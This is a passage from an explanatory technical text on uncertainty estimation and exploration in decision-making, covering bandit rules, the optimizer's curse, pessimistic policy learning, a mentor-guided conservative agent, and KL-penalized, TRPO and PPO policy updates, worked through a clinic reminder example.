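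Osband and colleagues then used all the methods except the slow simulation to make decisions in bandit problems with 1,000 actions. Over 50,000 rounds, methods with better joint predictions had lower regret, while accuracy on single labels had no significant relationship with regret. These results fit a theorem in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, which shows that accurate joint predictions lead to near-optimal decisions, whereas a system that predicts single outcomes almost perfectly can still do no better than random guessing in some decision problems.

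On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, an image classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, even though it was smaller than two of them combined. Its predictions for single images were about as good as those of the same classifier without the epinet. The experiment did not test decisions based on these predictions.

### Estimates for language-model policies

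A language model is also a policy, with a prompt as the case and a response as the action. Engineers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new responses. Reward models can be badly wrong about responses unlike those people compared.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) gave a reward model an ensemble of small output networks and used the ensemble's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. Their nine-billion-parameter language model, trained with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, matched conventional offline training on 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, they project that one million comparisons would match one billion under the conventional method.

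The tenfold gain can't all come from better estimates of uncertainty. The new method also updated the models after every batch of 64 prompts. It added a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevented a collapse in performance seen in earlier online methods. Asghari and colleagues simulated the feedback with a reward model based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They chose a larger model so that the preferences would be more complex than the trained models could represent.

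*POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of language-model policies on bootstrapped data, without a separate reward model. Differences between the policies reflect uncertainty about the reward. It is the first policy ensemble scaled to models with billions of parameters.

*RewardUQ* (2026) examines how good such uncertainty estimates are. Suppose a reward model scores one response at 2.0 ± 0.5 and another at 1.0 ± 0.4. The ranges don't overlap, so its prediction that the first is better counts as confident. Under the standard formula, people should choose the first about 73% of the time, with bounds of 52% and 87%. If they prefer the second, *RewardUQ* classes the prediction as confident but false. Across common ensemble and Bayesian methods, the size and initial training of the underlying language model mattered most. Most earlier projects started from general-purpose models and probably would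 have done better with one already trained to score responses.

### When the model class is wrong

All these methods start with a class of possible models and measure uncertainty only within that class. If no model in the class is accurate, they can assign high confidence to a false answer.

Suppose the clinic assumes that each extra sentence in a reminder changes the attendance rate by the same amount. It sends one-sentence texts to 4,000 patients, of whom 40% attend, and two-sentence texts to another 4,000, of whom 50% attend. The straight line through these results predicts 60% attendance for three sentences, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 63%. But if many patients stop reading before the end of a longer text, the true rate might be 35%. More data on the shorter texts would then only narrow the interval around the wrong prediction. A posterior or an ensemble restricted to straight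 lines would understate the uncertainty in the same way.

If the class included curves, the prediction for three sentences would be much less certain. A small trial would also help. If 20 patients got the longer text, about seven would attend at the true rate, but the line predicts 12. If the line were right, seven or fewer would attend only about 2% of the time.

The assumption that success rates stay constant can fail in the same way. If the default worked for 60% of its first 4,500 patients and 40% of the rest, the posterior would still have a mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.005, and the current rate would be about 20 spreads below the mean. Howard and colleagues' general method allows for changing rates, but its intervals then cover the average rate so far, which may be far from the rate for the next patient.

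When decisions come in sequence, a class of functions may not be enough even if it contains the true one. Jiang and Xie explain this with a standard algorithm that estimates future rewards in rounds. Each round fits a function to the immediate reward plus the previous round's estimate of later rewards. The class therefore has to contain good approximations to each round's target as well as the final answer. If it doesn't, the algorithm can fail even with good data.

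Neural networks can represent many more patterns than a straight line, but an ensemble's members usually share the same design and training data, so they can all make the same mistake. *The Neural Testbed* offers limited reassurance about this risk because it uses small networks both to create the problems and to solve them. Changing the size and internal functions of the networks that created the problems hardly altered the ranking of methods on joint predictions, but data from real patients may differ from all the problems these networks create.

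Intervals from reweighted logs depend much less on a model class. Like the doubly robust estimates they build on, Molitor's intervals tolerate a wrong reward model if the recorded probabilities are correct. They also require that policy values don't change and that the log covers the actions in question.

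## Choosing under uncertainty: optimism, sampling and pessimism

The clinic has a posterior for each of its three reminders, but it still has to decide which one to send. This table adds the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each posterior:

| Reminder | Successes | Mean | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance of being the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4,500 of 9,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 14% |
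| Trial | 6 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 47% |
| Untried | none | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 39% |

Four common rules for choosing the next reminder give different results. The greedy rule takes the highest mean and sends the trial reminder. An *upper-confidence* rule takes the highest upper limit and sends the untried one. A *lower-confidence* rule takes the highest lower limit and stays with the default. *Thompson sampling* selects each reminder at random, with the probability that it is the best.

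If the prior is right, the trial reminder is the best choice for the next patient alone, with a 58% chance of success compared with 54% for Thompson sampling and 50% for the other two rules. A clinic might still accept a lower chance now because later patients can benefit from what it learns. If it could learn all three true rates before sending any reminders, it would expect the best reminder to work for about 69% of patients. That is 11 percentage points more than it expects from always sending the trial reminder, or about 1,100 extra successes per 10,000 patients. A clinic that chooses only once and sees no further results can't get any of that gain.

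### Upper-confidence choice

An upper-confidence rule sends the option with the highest value of

(average reward so far) + √(L / 2n),

where n is the number of times the clinic has sent that option. With L = ln(2KT/δ), Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true rates of all K options stay within these margins for all T rounds.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the rule sends a reminder whose true rate is Δ below the best one's. Its upper limit must be at least as high as the best reminder's upper limit, which is at least the best true rate. But it is at most the reminder's own true rate plus two margins. Two margins must therefore add up to at least Δ, which becomes impossible after about 2L/Δ² sends of that reminder. Each of those sends loses Δ on average, so the total loss from the reminder can reach about 2L/Δ.

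In the example with five reminders and 10,000 patients, a δ of 5% makes L about 14.5. Trying the default, which is 10 points worse than the best reminder, loses at most about 290 successes. Trying the three weak reminders loses at most about 145 each, which brings the limit on total losses to about 725. With 100,000 patients, that limit rises only to about 840, while a clinic that never leaves its default loses 10,000. The guarantee holds only if the success rates don't change.

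Optimism works in a live system because its mistakes produce the data that correct them. If the untried reminder fails with the next patient, its 95th percentile drops from 0.95 to 0.78. This is below the trial reminder's 0.80, so the clinic sends the trial reminder next.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from William Thompson's 1933 work on medical trials. For each patient, the clinic draws one success rate at random from each reminder's posterior and sends the reminder with the highest draw. It updates the posteriors as results arrive. A reminder with a wide posterior sometimes gets a very high draw, so the clinic keeps trying it until there is enough data to rule it out.

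If the prior is right and the rates are fixed, the expected regret, averaged over the problems the prior allows, is at most √(KT ln K / 2). For five reminders and 10,000 patients, this is about 201 lost successes, half Exp3's bound of 401. Exp3's bound, however, needs no prior and holds for any sequence of results.

Random choice also suits systems that update in batches. If the clinic has to choose for 500 patients before it sees any results, the upper-confidence rule sends the untried reminder to all of them. Thompson sampling sends it to about 195, the trial reminder to 235 and the default to 70. The resulting log also includes all three reminders, each sent with a known probability, so the clinic can reweight it later to evaluate other policies.

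### Why the top estimate disappoints

Suppose the clinic tests 100 new texts on 100 patients each, and every text works half the time. Each estimate has a standard error σ of five percentage points. The highest of 100 independent normal errors averages about 2.5σ, so the best-scoring text will appear to work for about 62.5% of patients. If the clinic adopts it, attendance will be 50%. The test would overstate the best-scoring text's success rate by about 1.2σ with five texts and about 3.2σ with 1,000.

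Choosing the text with the highest estimate introduces bias even though each estimate is unbiased, because a text is more likely to be chosen if the error in its estimate is positive. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this effect from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

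The overestimate is harmless to patients in this example, since every text works equally well. *Valuing Winners* (2026) splits the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true rate into two parts, the gap between that estimate and the best option's true rate, and the regret from choosing the wrong option. Suppose the clinic also has an established text that works for 55% of patients, with 9,000 results behind it. The winner among the new texts is still estimated at 62.5%, so the clinic switches. That estimate is 7.5 points above the best true rate, and the clinic loses another 5 points by giving up the better text. Together these make up the 12.5-point gap between the new text's estimate and its true rate of 50%.

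Overestimates can also cost money directly. *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems* (2023) describes advertisers who choose the ad with the highest predicted value and then bid that value in an auction. They bid too much on average, and the auction adds to this bias by selecting the highest bid.

Smith and Winkler showed that the problem disappears if the prior and the model are right, because the chosen option then performs as well on average as its posterior mean predicts. But the clinic's earlier texts worked half the time, and if it gives that experience the weight of 100 patients, the winner's estimate falls only to about 56%, still above the established text's 55%. To set the right prior, the clinic would have needed to know that the new texts were all equally good, and it had no way to know that.

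### Lower-confidence choice

Subtracting a margin from each estimate gives a lower limit, which is furthest below the estimate for options with little data. The clinic needs a margin of about 3.3 standard errors for a 95% chance that none of the lower limits is above the true value. The new text with the highest estimate then has a lower limit of about 46%, compared with about 53% for the established text, so the clinic keeps the established text.

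Jiang and Xie explain why this works with a fixed set of data. Write R(a) for the true reward of an option and R⁻(a) for its lower limit, a\* for the best option and â for the one with the highest lower limit. If all the lower limits hold, then

R(a\*) − R(â) ≤ R(a\*) − R⁻(a\*).

The chosen option's true reward is at least its lower limit, which is at least as high as the best option's lower limit. The loss therefore depends only on how far the clinic's lower limit for the best option falls below that option's true reward. The guarantee for choosing the highest estimate instead depends on the largest error among all the options, so the data must cover every option well.

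The inequality also holds if a\* is any other option the clinic wants to match. With the three reminders, the clinic can be confident of doing almost as well as the default. If the untried reminder is the best, the guarantee gives almost no assurance of matching it, because that reminder's lower limit is close to zero.

*Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems* gives an example in which three ways of ranking recommendations from the same data lead to three different choices. The first recommendation received 1 click from 2 impressions, the second 3 from 7, and the third 33 from 93. The first has the highest raw click rate, at 50%. With a prior centered on 25%, the second has the highest posterior mean, at 36%. The third has a mean of 35% but much less uncertainty, so its lower limit is the highest. In the paper's simulations of an online shop, choosing by the lower limit significantly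 increased clicks. The advantage was largest when the logging policy explored little, the data were scarce and there were many products to choose from.

*Counterfactual risk minimization* applies the same approach to whole policies that the clinic evaluates from a log. A common version chooses the policy with the highest estimated value minus a multiple of its standard error. This table uses the earlier log, in which 90% of 10,000 patients got the default and 2.5% got each alternative. It assumes that results match their averages and subtracts three standard errors:

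| New policy | Estimated value | Standard error | Penalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.500 | 0.006 | 0.483 |
| 12% best alternative, 88% default | 0.512 | 0.007 | 0.490 |
| Always the best alternative | 0.600 | 0.049 | 0.454 |

The mixture scores highest. If the clinic adopts it, the next 10,000 patients provide about 1,200 results for the best alternative instead of 250. Reweighting this new log gives a penalized value of about 0.535 for always sending the best alternative, higher than for any mixture with the default. The clinic raises the share of patients sent the best alternative from 2.5% to 12% and then straight to 100%, which shows that a pessimistic choice can lead to a very large step once the evidence supports it.

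### How pessimism traps a live learner

The clinic could take that second step only because its first log contained some results for the alternatives. Suppose instead that it always sends whichever of the three reminders has the highest lower limit and never explores otherwise. It sends the default, whose lower limit is 0.49. The new results make the default's estimate slightly more precise and leave the other two lower limits at 0.35 and 0.05. If the default keeps working half the time, the clinic will never send anything else, even if the untried reminder would work for 90% of patients.

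Unlike the greedy system, a lower-confidence rule can get stuck without bad luck, because a lack of data is enough to rule an option out. The clinic would switch from its default reminder only if the default's lower limit fell below another reminder's, for example if the default began to work for only 30% of patients.

Jiang and Xie describe optimism as leaving the existing data and pessimism as staying within them. Most real systems fall somewhere between learning live and learning from a fixed log, because they wait days or weeks for results. *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems* cites a study of music recommendation with delayed feedback in which Thompson sampling with pessimistic priors outperformed purely optimistic methods.

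The effect of pessimism also depends on what the clinic is pessimistic about. Suppose it chooses only between the default, known to work half the time, and a reminder that could have any success rate from 0 to 1. The default has the better worst-case reward, but the two have the same worst-case regret, because either option could turn out to be 0.5 worse than the other. Sending each to half the patients cuts the worst-case regret to 0.25, so a clinic that guards against regret in this way would explore. Jiang and Xie give a similar example.

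### Online Pessimistic Policy Learning

Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, show that a live learner can use pessimism and still have low regret. Their algorithm, Online Pessimistic Policy Learning, starts with a set of permitted policies and doesn't need a model of how rewards arise. It repeats these steps for every case:

1. Draw an action from the current policy and log the result.
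2. For each permitted policy, calculate the inverse propensity weight of every record, based on the policy that was running at the time. Cap these weights at a limit α.
3. Subtract 1 from each weight, multiply by the reward and average over all the records. This estimates how much better the policy would do than the past policies did.
4. Subtract a penalty for uncertainty, and use the policy with the highest result for the next case.

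Up to constants and logarithms, the penalty for a simple set of policies is

σ × √(ln(1/δ) / t) + α × ln(1/δ) / t

after t rounds. Here σ² is the average squared difference between the capped weights and 1, and δ is the allowed probability of error. A policy identical to all the past ones has weights of exactly 1, so its σ is zero. The penalty grows as a policy moves away from what the system has already done, and shrinks as data accumulate.

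The cap has a similar effect. In the most favorable case, Girard and colleagues set it at 2 + ln t, which is about 11.2 after 10,000 rounds. With the clinic's log, a policy that always sends the best alternative reminder has weights of 40 on the relevant records. Capping those weights at 11.2 cuts the policy's estimated value from 0.60 to about 0.17. A policy that sends this reminder to up to 28% of patients stays under the cap, so its estimate isn't reduced. As the system sends the reminder more often, the weights for larger policy changes fall and the cap rises.

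The regret guarantee depends on a condition that links a policy's shortfall to its coverage. Let π\* be the best permitted policy. For every permitted policy π, the variance of the weights π\*/π on data from π must be at most a constant times

(value of π\* − value of π)^β,

for some β between 0 and 1. A policy that performs almost as well as the best one must therefore also choose similar actions, so its data are useful for evaluating the best one. A higher β gives a stronger guarantee. For policies with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, and ignoring constants and some logarithms, the regret bounds grow like this:

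| β | Growth of the bound | Increase from 10,000 to 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | √T | 10 times |
| 1/2 | T^(1/3) | 4.6 times |
| 1 | (ln T)² | 2.3 times |

β tends to be high when few cases have two actions that are almost equally good. If the gap between the best two actions is spread evenly down to zero, for instance, β can be 1/2, provided that the best permitted policy is optimal and every policy gives the best action some minimum probability. Larger sets of policies have slower rates.

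The same condition helps the algorithm avoid the trap. Suppose the clinic's policies choose only between the default and the best alternative. A policy that sends the best alternative to 5% of patients has a weight variance of about 17 relative to the best policy, which sends it to 95%. If the permitted range were 0.1% to 99.9%, the variance at the bottom of the range would be about 1,000, but the shortfall would still be about 0.1. As the minimum probability approaches zero, no fixed constant can satisfy the condition.

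The theorem measures the size of the policy set by the logarithms of the action probabilities, which become infinite at zero. Girard and colleagues therefore recommend policies that always give each action some chance, although the theorem doesn't state a minimum probability as an assumption. Every permitted policy then explores a little, so pessimism can reduce exploration but not end it.

The regret figures don't include the successes lost to that exploration, because they compare the system with the best *permitted* policy. With a 5% minimum, even that policy sends the default to 5% of patients. Over 10,000 patients, this results in about 50 fewer successes than always sending the best alternative.

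The experiments support the method, though none of them used a live system. In a simulation where results depended on earlier ones, a variance penalty clearly improved the choice of action. On standard datasets converted to bandit problems, the algorithm tended to beat other policy-learning methods as the problems became more complex. In other simulations, regret grew more slowly at higher values of β, as the theory predicts.

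The algorithm also did much better than linear versions of upper-confidence choice and Thompson sampling on the wheel bandit problem. Cases are points on a disc, and a safe action earns 1.2 on average in every case. Near the edge, in about 10% of cases, one of four other actions earns 50. A policy that finds all of these earns about 6 per case, but a linear reward model can't represent the pattern and can choose the safe action instead. This result is stronger evidence of the danger of a wrong reward model than of the benefits of pessimism, since the optimistic methods had the wrong model and the pessimistic one didn't need a model.

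The algorithm has to search all the permitted policies in every round, which is difficult in practice because the function it maximizes generally has many local peaks. Girard and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee still holds when the search is approximate.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Giving every action some chance of being chosen is reasonable for text reminders, but unacceptable if one action could cause a disaster. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealized agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

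The agent starts with a list of *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow any sequence of actions. It keeps a posterior over these models and selects the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 95%. It then picks the policy whose lowest value across the selected models is highest.

Suppose a clinic has three world-models for a new text. The first has a probability of 70% and predicts that 80% of patients will attend. The second has a probability of 27% and predicts 20% attendance. The third has a probability of 3% and predicts that the text will offend all the patients and none will ever attend again. All three predict 50% attendance for the default. At a pessimism level of 95%, the agent considers the first two models. The new text's worst case is then 20%, so the agent prefers the default, even though the new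 text has higher average attendance. At a level of 98%, the agent would also consider the third model.

Before each action, the agent decides whether to ask its mentor to act instead. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior from their posteriors, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero. The random draws are modeled on Thompson sampling. If the mentor's value is 0.6, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent asks with 5% probability.

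Cohen and Hutter prove two main results. The first is that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. In one example where the agent does better than the mentor, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

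The second result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers can't describe the event in advance. The proof uses a copy of the true world-model that behaves identically until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then, no observation can distinguish the copy from the true model, so their relative probabilities don't change. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include the copy among the models it considers, any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

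The probability that the agent ever breaks such a precedent is at most

(1 − pessimism level) / (prior probability of the copy).

The pessimism level may have to be extremely high. If the copy of the true model has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a pessimism level of 99.999999%. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because the agent can then start by assigning a much higher probability to the true model and its copy.

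The theorem doesn't protect against disasters that the mentor causes. It applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may avoid a helpful action that nobody has tried. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The guarantees have major limitations. The full calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple. That set must include the true world and, for the theorem about precedents, the disastrous copies as well. The performance results cover only the long run and don't specify how long the agent needs a mentor. Cohen and Hutter point out that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments, where one early action can do permanent damage, as with the reminder that offended a whole community.

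### Evidence against penalizing uncertainty

Ni and colleagues, whose ensemble disagreed ten times as much about a missing action, also tested whether penalizing that uncertainty helps. The known action succeeded half the time, and the agents had 100 rounds to act. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the known action. An agent without a penalty tried the missing action and then kept whichever action looked better. It lost slightly when the missing action was worse and gained a lot when it was better.

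Testing the untried reminder on a few patients first can make the possible gains much larger than the losses. Suppose the clinic sends it to 10 of its next 100 patients, and uses it for the other 90 only if at least six of the 10 attend. Compared with using the default for everyone, about three fewer patients attend on average if the reminder works for 20% of patients, and about 29 more attend if it works for 80%. If all success rates are equally likely, about 60 patients attend on average under this rule, compared with 50 under the default.

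Ni and colleagues then built NEUBAY, which learns robot control from fixed datasets without penalizing uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of 100 world-models and a policy that adapts to what it observes during use. NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, but the best competing method had a higher average on each group of tasks. NEUBAY scored 80.1 against 83.6 on one group of walking and running tasks, and 28.8 against 64.9 on a set of mazes. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, 5 of 7 with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

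They also added penalties of different strengths to NEUBAY. These are the average scores, leaving out some tasks on which the method scored zero:

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
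| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties usually did harm, but their effect varied widely. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favors the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version. They tuned them in the true environment, which a team working only from a log can't do.

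NEUBAY also limits how far it relies on its models. It stops a simulated sequence of actions when the models' uncertainty exceeds the highest level found in the dataset, but it does not penalize actions for uncertainty. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring that penalty where safety is critical.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, tested a penalty on a simulated robot arm that learns from comparisons between pairs of movements. During training, their system plans optimistically, adding a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the robot's motion and the long-term value. Across ten tasks its success rate averaged 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for a version without the optimistic parts. On four tasks they also reversed the sign of the bonus at test time, so that the planner avoided uncertain movements:

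| Task | Standard evaluation | With uncertainty penalty | Standard error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a coffee button | 86.2% | 51.0% | 22.3 |
| Open a faucet | 89.5% | 85.9% | 20.0 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 36.4% | 6.4% | 0.0 |
| Open a drawer | 77.7% | 30.8% | 23.7 |

Success fell on all four tasks, although the difference for the faucet is far too small to mean much given the standard error. In the standard evaluation, the robot used its learned policy with no bonus or penalty. The other evaluation used the planner with a penalty, so some of the drop could come from switching to the planner rather than from the penalty. Nabail and colleagues suspect that their uncertainty estimates show where the robot could learn something, and are a poor guide to where it might fail. A penalty based on such estimates would steer the robot away from unfamiliar movements, whether or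 not they were dangerous.

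## Limiting how far one update moves the policy

A pessimistic choice can still change the policy a great deal. In the earlier example, the clinic went straight from sending its best alternative reminder to 12% of patients to sending it to everyone. A small-step update limits how far the policy moves, even when the estimates favor a bigger change. The main argument for such a limit is that a system's decisions affect later results, so an estimate made under one policy becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

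Suppose a clinic has always sent gentle texts. Its patients respond well to an occasional urgent text but quickly tire of them, so attendance depends on the last two texts:

| Previous text | Gentle text now | Urgent text now |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 60% | 90% |
| Urgent | 50% | 20% |

A single urgent text raises attendance by 30 percentage points, then lowers attendance after the next text by 10, for a net gain of 20. That estimate is correct as long as nearly all the other texts are gentle. A clinic that used it to predict the effect of sending only urgent texts would expect 80% attendance but get 20%.

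If the clinic makes a random share α of its texts urgent, attendance in percent is 60 + 20α − 60α². The gain is proportional to α because each urgent text adds 20 points. The loss is proportional to α² because it occurs only when one urgent text follows another. Attendance peaks at about 61.7% when α is 1/6 and drops below 60% once α exceeds 1/3.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built a general method on this pattern. *Conservative policy iteration* estimates which actions work best under the current policy π, constructs a policy π′ that usually chooses them, and then adopts the mixture

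π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

The guarantee uses a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Values are scaled so that a policy earning 1 every time has a value of 1. Let A be the average gain from letting π′ choose one action and then going back to π, across the situations that π encounters. Let ε be the largest average gain or loss from doing this in any one situation. Then

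improvement ≥ α / (1 − γ) × [A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

A simpler and weaker version uses only the largest possible reward, R:

improvement ≥ αA / (1 − γ) − 2α²R / (1 − γ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best share of α = (1 − γ)A / (4R) and a guaranteed improvement of A² / (8R). For this guarantee, the new policy only has to be better on average, whereas switching to it completely is sure to help only if it chooses well in every situation.

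These guarantees can be extremely conservative. With γ at 0.9, an urgent text in the example gains 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.21, or an A of 0.021 after scaling. The simple formula sets the share of urgent texts at 0.05%. The tighter bound, with ε at 0.039, sets it at 1.9% and guarantees an improvement of 0.18 percentage points. The best share is actually about 19%, which improves the policy's value by about 2 points.

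Small steps also don't help a system find good actions it rarely tries. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 positions where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that chooses at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal, and until then there is no evidence about which way to change it. Their algorithm avoids this by restarting from a wide range of situations. This is possible in a simulator, but a clinic can't return a patient to an earlier state.

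Greedy updates are also prone to the optimizer's curse. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to systems that approximate values with a model.

### The KL-penalized update

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, so most modern methods penalize or limit some distance between the old policy and the new one. With an estimated reward r(a) for each action, a KL-penalized update chooses the probabilities p(a) that maximize

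Σ p(a) r(a) − (1/η) Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / p_old(a)].

Raising p(a) changes this expression at the rate r(a) − (1/η)(ln[p(a) / p_old(a)] + 1). At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise moving some probability from one action to another would help. It follows that ln[p(a) / p_old(a)] equals η × r(a) plus a constant, so

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated reward).

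This is Hedge's formula with an estimate in place of the latest result. Suppose the clinic sends its default to 90% of patients and each of the four alternatives to 2.5%, and its estimates equal the true success rates. One update gives these shares:

| η | Best alternative (60%) | Default (50%) | Three weak reminders (40%) | KL divergence from old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2.5% | 90% | 7.5% | 0 |
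| 1 | 2.8% | 90.4% | 6.8% | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 17% | 82% | 0.9% | 0.23 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.2% | almost 0 | 3.7 |

Now suppose the estimate for the best alternative is wrong and it really works for only 40% of patients. The next table shows the change in attendance over the next 10,000 patients, compared with leaving the policy alone:

| η | If the true rate is 60% | If the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
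| 1 | +10 | +4 |
| 20 | +209 | −78 |
| 100 | +1,048 | −898 |

The smallest update helps even when the estimate is wrong, because it moves some patients from the weak reminders to the default. If the two rates are equally likely, the updates at 20 and 100 have similar average gains, about 66 and 75, but the larger one risks far more. The smaller one also sends the reminder to about 1,700 patients, enough to measure its success rate with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so the next update can correct the estimate if it is wrong.

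Limiting the size of each update doesn't replace pessimism or exploration. The penalty doesn't depend on how much evidence supports an estimate, so a reminder that worked for 6 of 10 patients gets the same boost as one that worked for 6,000 of 10,000. A reminder with a probability of zero also stays at zero, because the update only multiplies existing probabilities.

### The last policy or the first

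The penalty's effect depends heavily on which policy it measures distance from. Suppose the clinic makes five updates at η = 20 and its estimates stay the same. If each penalty measures distance from the *last* policy, the factors multiply, and the result is the same as one update at η = 100, with 99.8% of patients getting the favored reminder. If each penalty measures distance from the *starting* policy, 17% of patients get that reminder after every update, however precise the estimates become.

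For Hedge, the two penalties were equivalent because the total reward kept growing and eventually outweighed the penalty for distance from the starting policy. Here the estimates are averages, which don't grow, so the two penalties have different effects. Penalizing distance from the last policy limits how fast the policy changes, which gives the clinic time to notice a mistake. But if the same error persists in every estimate, five small steps do as much damage as one large one. Penalizing distance from a fixed policy limits the total change, but also limits how much the system can ever improve.

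Engineers often use the fixed kind of penalty to train language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the best policy under such a penalty is a posterior, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward) as the evidence. That policy keeps some probability on every response the starting model could give, instead of always giving the one with the highest reward.

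### Trust regions

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended Kakade and Langford's guarantee from mixtures to any random policy. They showed that

true value ≥ value estimated under the old policy − C × (largest KL divergence in any situation),

where C = 4γε / (1 − γ)², ε is now the largest gain or loss from any single action, and values are plain discounted totals. If the policy doesn't change, the right side equals its true value. A policy that maximizes the right side therefore can't be worse than the old one, provided the estimated gains are exact.

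In practice C is far too large. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, C is about 39,600. For small steps, using this C is like using the KL-penalized update with η at 0.0025, which would raise the best reminder's share from 2.5% to less than 2.501%.

The recommended algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a *trust region*. It maximizes the estimated value while keeping the average KL divergence below a limit δ. With δ at 0.02, one update could raise the best reminder's share from 2.5% to about 6%. TRPO usually improved the policy at each step in experiments, but the strict guarantee no longer applies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that a step inside the trust region can still make the policy worse, with a worst-case loss that depends on δ.

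Limiting only the average change also allows large changes in rare situations. A δ of 0.02 permits a KL divergence of 2 for 1% of patients if the policy stays the same for the other 99%. Replacing a worst-case limit with an average is also common for language models. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, starts from a bound on the worst prompt and then constrains the average over a batch.

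### PPO and its clipped ratio

TRPO's constrained problem is expensive to solve for large networks. *Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, is a simpler method from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and the *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result. It then maximizes the average of

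min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage),

where the clipped ratio can't go below 0.8 or above 1.2 at the usual setting.

Suppose the clinic sent a reminder with a 2.5% probability and the patient came. Raising that probability improves the objective only up to 3%. After a bad result, lowering it improves the objective only down to 2%. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum keeps the full incentive to bring it back. If each update raised the probability by 20%, a reminder would need 17 updates to get from 2.5% to over 50%. The default has a probability of 90%, so its upper limit is 108% and never applies.

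PPO makes several passes over the same batch of data, which is risky without a limit on how far the policy can move. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, training without any limit averaged −0.39, mostly because it did much worse than random on one task. Clipping at 20% scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a tighter limit of 10% and 0.70 for a looser one of 30%. The best KL penalty toward the previous policy scored 0.74, using a coefficient that doubled when an update moved the policy too far and halved when it moved the policy too little.

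Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability ratio past a set limit, but it doesn't keep the ratio within that limit. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, even though the clip was at 1.2. All the records share one network, so a clipped record's ratio can still change when other records change the network's weights. In a sample of more than a million records, the overall update pushed the ratio further past the limit 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

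Keeping the ratio in range does little to limit changes to the rest of the policy. If the clinic's record shows that it sent the default, PPO checks only the default's probability. That probability could stay at 90% while the other 10% moves entirely to one weak reminder. The KL divergence between the two policies, measured in TRPO's direction, would then be infinite, because reminders that used to have some chance now have none. Wang, He and colleagues tested a version of PPO that pushes ratios back into range and uses KL divergence to decide when to do so. It learned faster and performed better than PPO. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, warns that clipping is neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee.

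### What language-model training keeps and drops

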